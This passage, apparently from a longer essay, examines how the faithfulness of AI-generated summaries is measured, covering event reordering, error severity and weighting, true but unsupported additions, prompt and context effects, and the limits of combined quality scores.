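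Most of the five problems would pass an entailment test. The paper gives the source "Jack eats an orange. John eats an apple" and the summary "He eats an apple", which is true of John and false of Jack. The researchers treat summaries with incomplete references, incomplete links or biased selections as entailed. Overall, 30.3% of the summaries had at least one of the problems, and at most 5% had an incorrect reference or link. So at least a quarter of the summaries had only problems that would not lower the percentage entailed.

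The order of events can also mislead, even when every event is real. In an example from *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025), Mike is violent towards Amy, they break up, and she later goes out with John. A rearranged version puts the outing with John first, which shifts the blame to Amy by making Mike's violence look like a response.

The researchers built 1,303 test cases of this kind from summaries of books and television episodes. They had GPT-4o-mini split each summary into events, then write a new version with the events in a different order. They measured how often automatic judges scored a correct summary higher than a rearranged one, where guessing would give 50%. A method that checks one atomic fact at a time scored 50.5%. The same underlying model scored 64.2% when it judged the whole text, the best result among the 17 methods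 tested. A new method that checks both the facts and the order of events did more than 8% better than the existing fact-by-fact and sentence-by-sentence methods.

People might do better than these judges. GPT-4o-mini was instructed to present each event as happening after the previous ones, so an annotator who reads every sentence in context could reject some as false. In a check of 200 rearranged summaries, annotators found that the meaning had changed in at least 96% at every level of difficulty. But they compared each one with a correct summary of about 260 words, not with the source, and the sources average about 4,200 words.

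After labelling the sentences, annotators can therefore also judge whether someone who read only the summary would come to believe something that the source contradicts or does not support. A reader of the bridge summary would wrongly believe that the bridge is open. If annotators write the belief down, a second person can check it. Researchers should publish this judgment separately from the percentage, because annotators tend to agree less about whole summaries than about sentences.

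A label for misleading content also needs clear examples. Schmidtová and colleagues gave crowd workers such a label for information taken out of context, and the workers applied it to 19% of the hotel highlights. The true share may be much lower, because in-house experts rejected many of the workers' marks.

### Serious and trivial errors

The percentage counts a wrong drug dose the same as a wrong adjective, and the kind of word involved doesn't reliably show how serious an error is. Kahl and colleagues report a case in which a summary described a patient's aortic stenosis, a narrowing of a heart valve, as moderate when the cardiology note described it as severe. This error could have affected the patient's treatment.

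Giving worse errors more weight is an obvious remedy, but which system ranks higher can then depend on the weights. Suppose system A makes six minor errors in 100 sentences and system B makes two major ones. B has the higher percentage entailed, 98% against 94%. If a major error counts twice as much as a minor one, B is still ahead, with 4 error points to A's 6. If it counts five times as much, B has 10 points and A is ahead. The systems tie at a weight of three, and the annotations don't show whether the right weight is higher or lower than that.

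Experts also disagree about which errors are serious. For *Retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability in text-based radiology question answering*, three radiologists rated the likely clinical consequences of 572 wrong answers to multiple-choice questions as low, moderate or high. Their agreement was low (Fleiss's kappa 0.18). In *Large language models show distinct multidimensional performance profiles and variable reproducibility*, reviewers of model answers about bone stress injuries agreed less about harm than about any other quality. Neither study involved summaries, but a rater who judges how serious an error in a summary is must also predict its consequences.

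Annotators may not notice the same errors. *Medical Hallucinations in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (2025) describes a medical summary that omitted a patient's gastric bypass (a major stomach operation) and got the timing of some visits wrong. One annotator marked the missing operation, while the other two focused on the dates.

Some of this disagreement is reasonable because the harm from an error depends on who reads the summary and what they do next. A wrong appointment date matters much more to a patient who has only the summary than to a receptionist with the calendar open.

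A few error categories defined by their consequences are easier to defend than numerical weights. For example, Asgari and colleagues classify an error as major if it could change the patient's diagnosis or treatment. In their notes, 1.47% of sentences contained a hallucination of any kind, and 0.65% contained a major one. Readers who have both figures can apply their own weights.

*Evaluating large language models for drafting emergency department encounter summaries* reports that individual errors had a low potential for harm on average, but one dangerous error among many harmless ones would barely change that average. *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care* measures severity separately, with an "Impact Score" for errors in addition to a rating of each summary on ten qualities, such as accuracy and clarity.

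### False sources and true additions

A faithful summary repeats its source's errors, and correcting one can lower the percentage. If a travel article calls Sydney the capital of Australia and the summary says Canberra, judges would mark that sentence as not entailed by the article.

Unsupported content is often true. In *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021) examined 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries that BART generated from BBC articles in the XSum dataset. In one article, a "Mr Juncker" addresses the European Parliament about the migrant crisis. The summary calls him "European Commission President Jean-Claude Juncker", which is correct and probably helpful, although neither his title nor his first name is in the article.

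| Status of the name, place, date or number | Count | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Supported by the article | 1,921 | 67.7% |
| Unsupported but true | 441 | 15.5% |
| Unsupported, and false or impossible to verify | 421 | 14.8% |
| Taken from the article but misused | 55 | 1.9% |

Just over half of the unsupported items were therefore true. In the 2020 study of XSum by Maynez and colleagues, annotators accepted only about 6% of summaries with added content as factual, but they judged whole summaries rather than individual items. One false detail was enough to fail a summary with several true ones, and all three annotators had to accept a summary for it to count as factual. Cao and colleagues also examined names and numbers, which are easier to get right than the added motives and causes they left out.

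The high share of true additions may be specific to XSum, whose reference summaries often add such details, so it isn't a good reason to excuse hallucinations in general.

Annotators can check the sentences that are not entailed against outside evidence and label each one true, false or unverifiable. If 90 of 100 sentences are entailed and four of the other ten turn out to be true, the study can report 90% faithful and 94% faithful or true. The second figure still includes any entailed sentences that repeat the source's mistakes. To catch those mistakes, someone has to check the entailed sentences too, which takes much more work.

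### Causes and other conditions

The judgments do not show why a sentence failed. The model may have misread the source, filled a gap with information from its training data, or followed a prompt that asked for details the source lacked. The sentence may also have failed because an annotator left a source unit off the list. Researchers usually have to change one condition and measure again to find the cause.

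Lee and colleagues replaced personal details, such as phone numbers and addresses, with placeholders in 25 booking conversations, then had six models summarise both versions. Faithfulness fell by 1.0 to 3.8 points for every model, and even GPT-4-turbo dropped from 100% to 98%. The researchers attribute the fall to models filling in the placeholders with invented or incorrect details. That explanation is convincing because the rest of each conversation stayed the same.

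Prompts are harder to study because developers tend to change several things at once. When Asgari and colleagues replaced one structured prompt with another, major hallucinations in 25 notes fell from four to one and major omissions from 24 to 10. The second prompt had a different template, new style rules and an instruction to include important negative findings, so it's unclear which change helped. The fall from four to one could also be due to chance. They also tested extracting facts before writing the note, which had a much larger effect. It multiplied hallucinations by six and nearly doubled major omissions, from 24 with the first of these prompts to 47.

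Sometimes a summary lacks information because the model never received it. The tool that Kahl and colleagues tested could process only 8,192 tokens (words or parts of words) at a time, including its own output. Physicians complained about this limit in 27 comments. In one, a physician wrote that it had restricted the summary to two notes; the model never received the rest.

A percentage describes a model with particular settings, and changing those settings can change how faithful its summaries are. In *Understanding LLM Reasoning for Abstractive Summarization*, Yuan and Zhang (2025) compared eight prompting strategies and three reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer, on eight datasets. Strategies that made the reasoning explicit often brought summaries closer to the human references but sometimes made them less faithful. Giving the reasoning models a larger reasoning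 budget did not reliably help and could reduce factual consistency.

A high percentage also cannot show that a model will be as faithful on other kinds of document. In UniSumEval, Mixtral, an open-weight model, was the most faithful of the nine summarisers on short non-dialogue texts and long dialogues, GPT-4-turbo on short dialogues, and Claude 2.1 on long non-dialogue texts. Some of these leads were only a few tenths of a point, so chance may have decided the order. But GPT-4-turbo's own scores differed much more, from 99.0% on short dialogues to 92.6% on long ones.

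A hospital or newspaper that wants to know how a summariser will perform should test it on a random sample of its own documents, using the prompt it intends to use. The result would still not predict the system's accuracy at other tasks, such as answering questions without a source document.

### One narrow measure among several

It might seem better to replace the percentage with a single score for overall quality. Liu, Ding and Henao (2026), in *Learning to Control Summaries with Score Ranking*, show what a combined score can hide. Coverage and conciseness compete for a limited number of words, so improving one often harms the other. A summary with 90% coverage and 10% conciseness has the same total as one with 50% on both. The harmonic mean, which penalises imbalance, separates them:

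harmonic mean = 2 ÷ (1 ÷ coverage + 1 ÷ conciseness)

The first summary scores 18% and the second 50%. But a summary with 10% coverage and 90% conciseness also scores 18%, although it has the opposite fault. Including faithfulness in such an average would be worse, because a system could offset invented content by covering more of the source.

The percentage entailed is useful because it measures only one thing. If an update raises coverage but lowers the percentage, a combined score might not change, but developers can tell from the separate scores that the system now conveys more of the source and that a larger share of its sentences lack support.

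Extra measures take more work. For UniSumEval, annotators judged the faithfulness of 8,133 sentences, but to measure coverage and conciseness they considered 101,013 pairs of key facts and sentences. Copying takes much less work to measure because software can count shared words. Severity needs grading only for the sentences that fail. If a study has room for one more round of human judgments, it should probably measure coverage, since a system can raise its percentage most easily by writing less.
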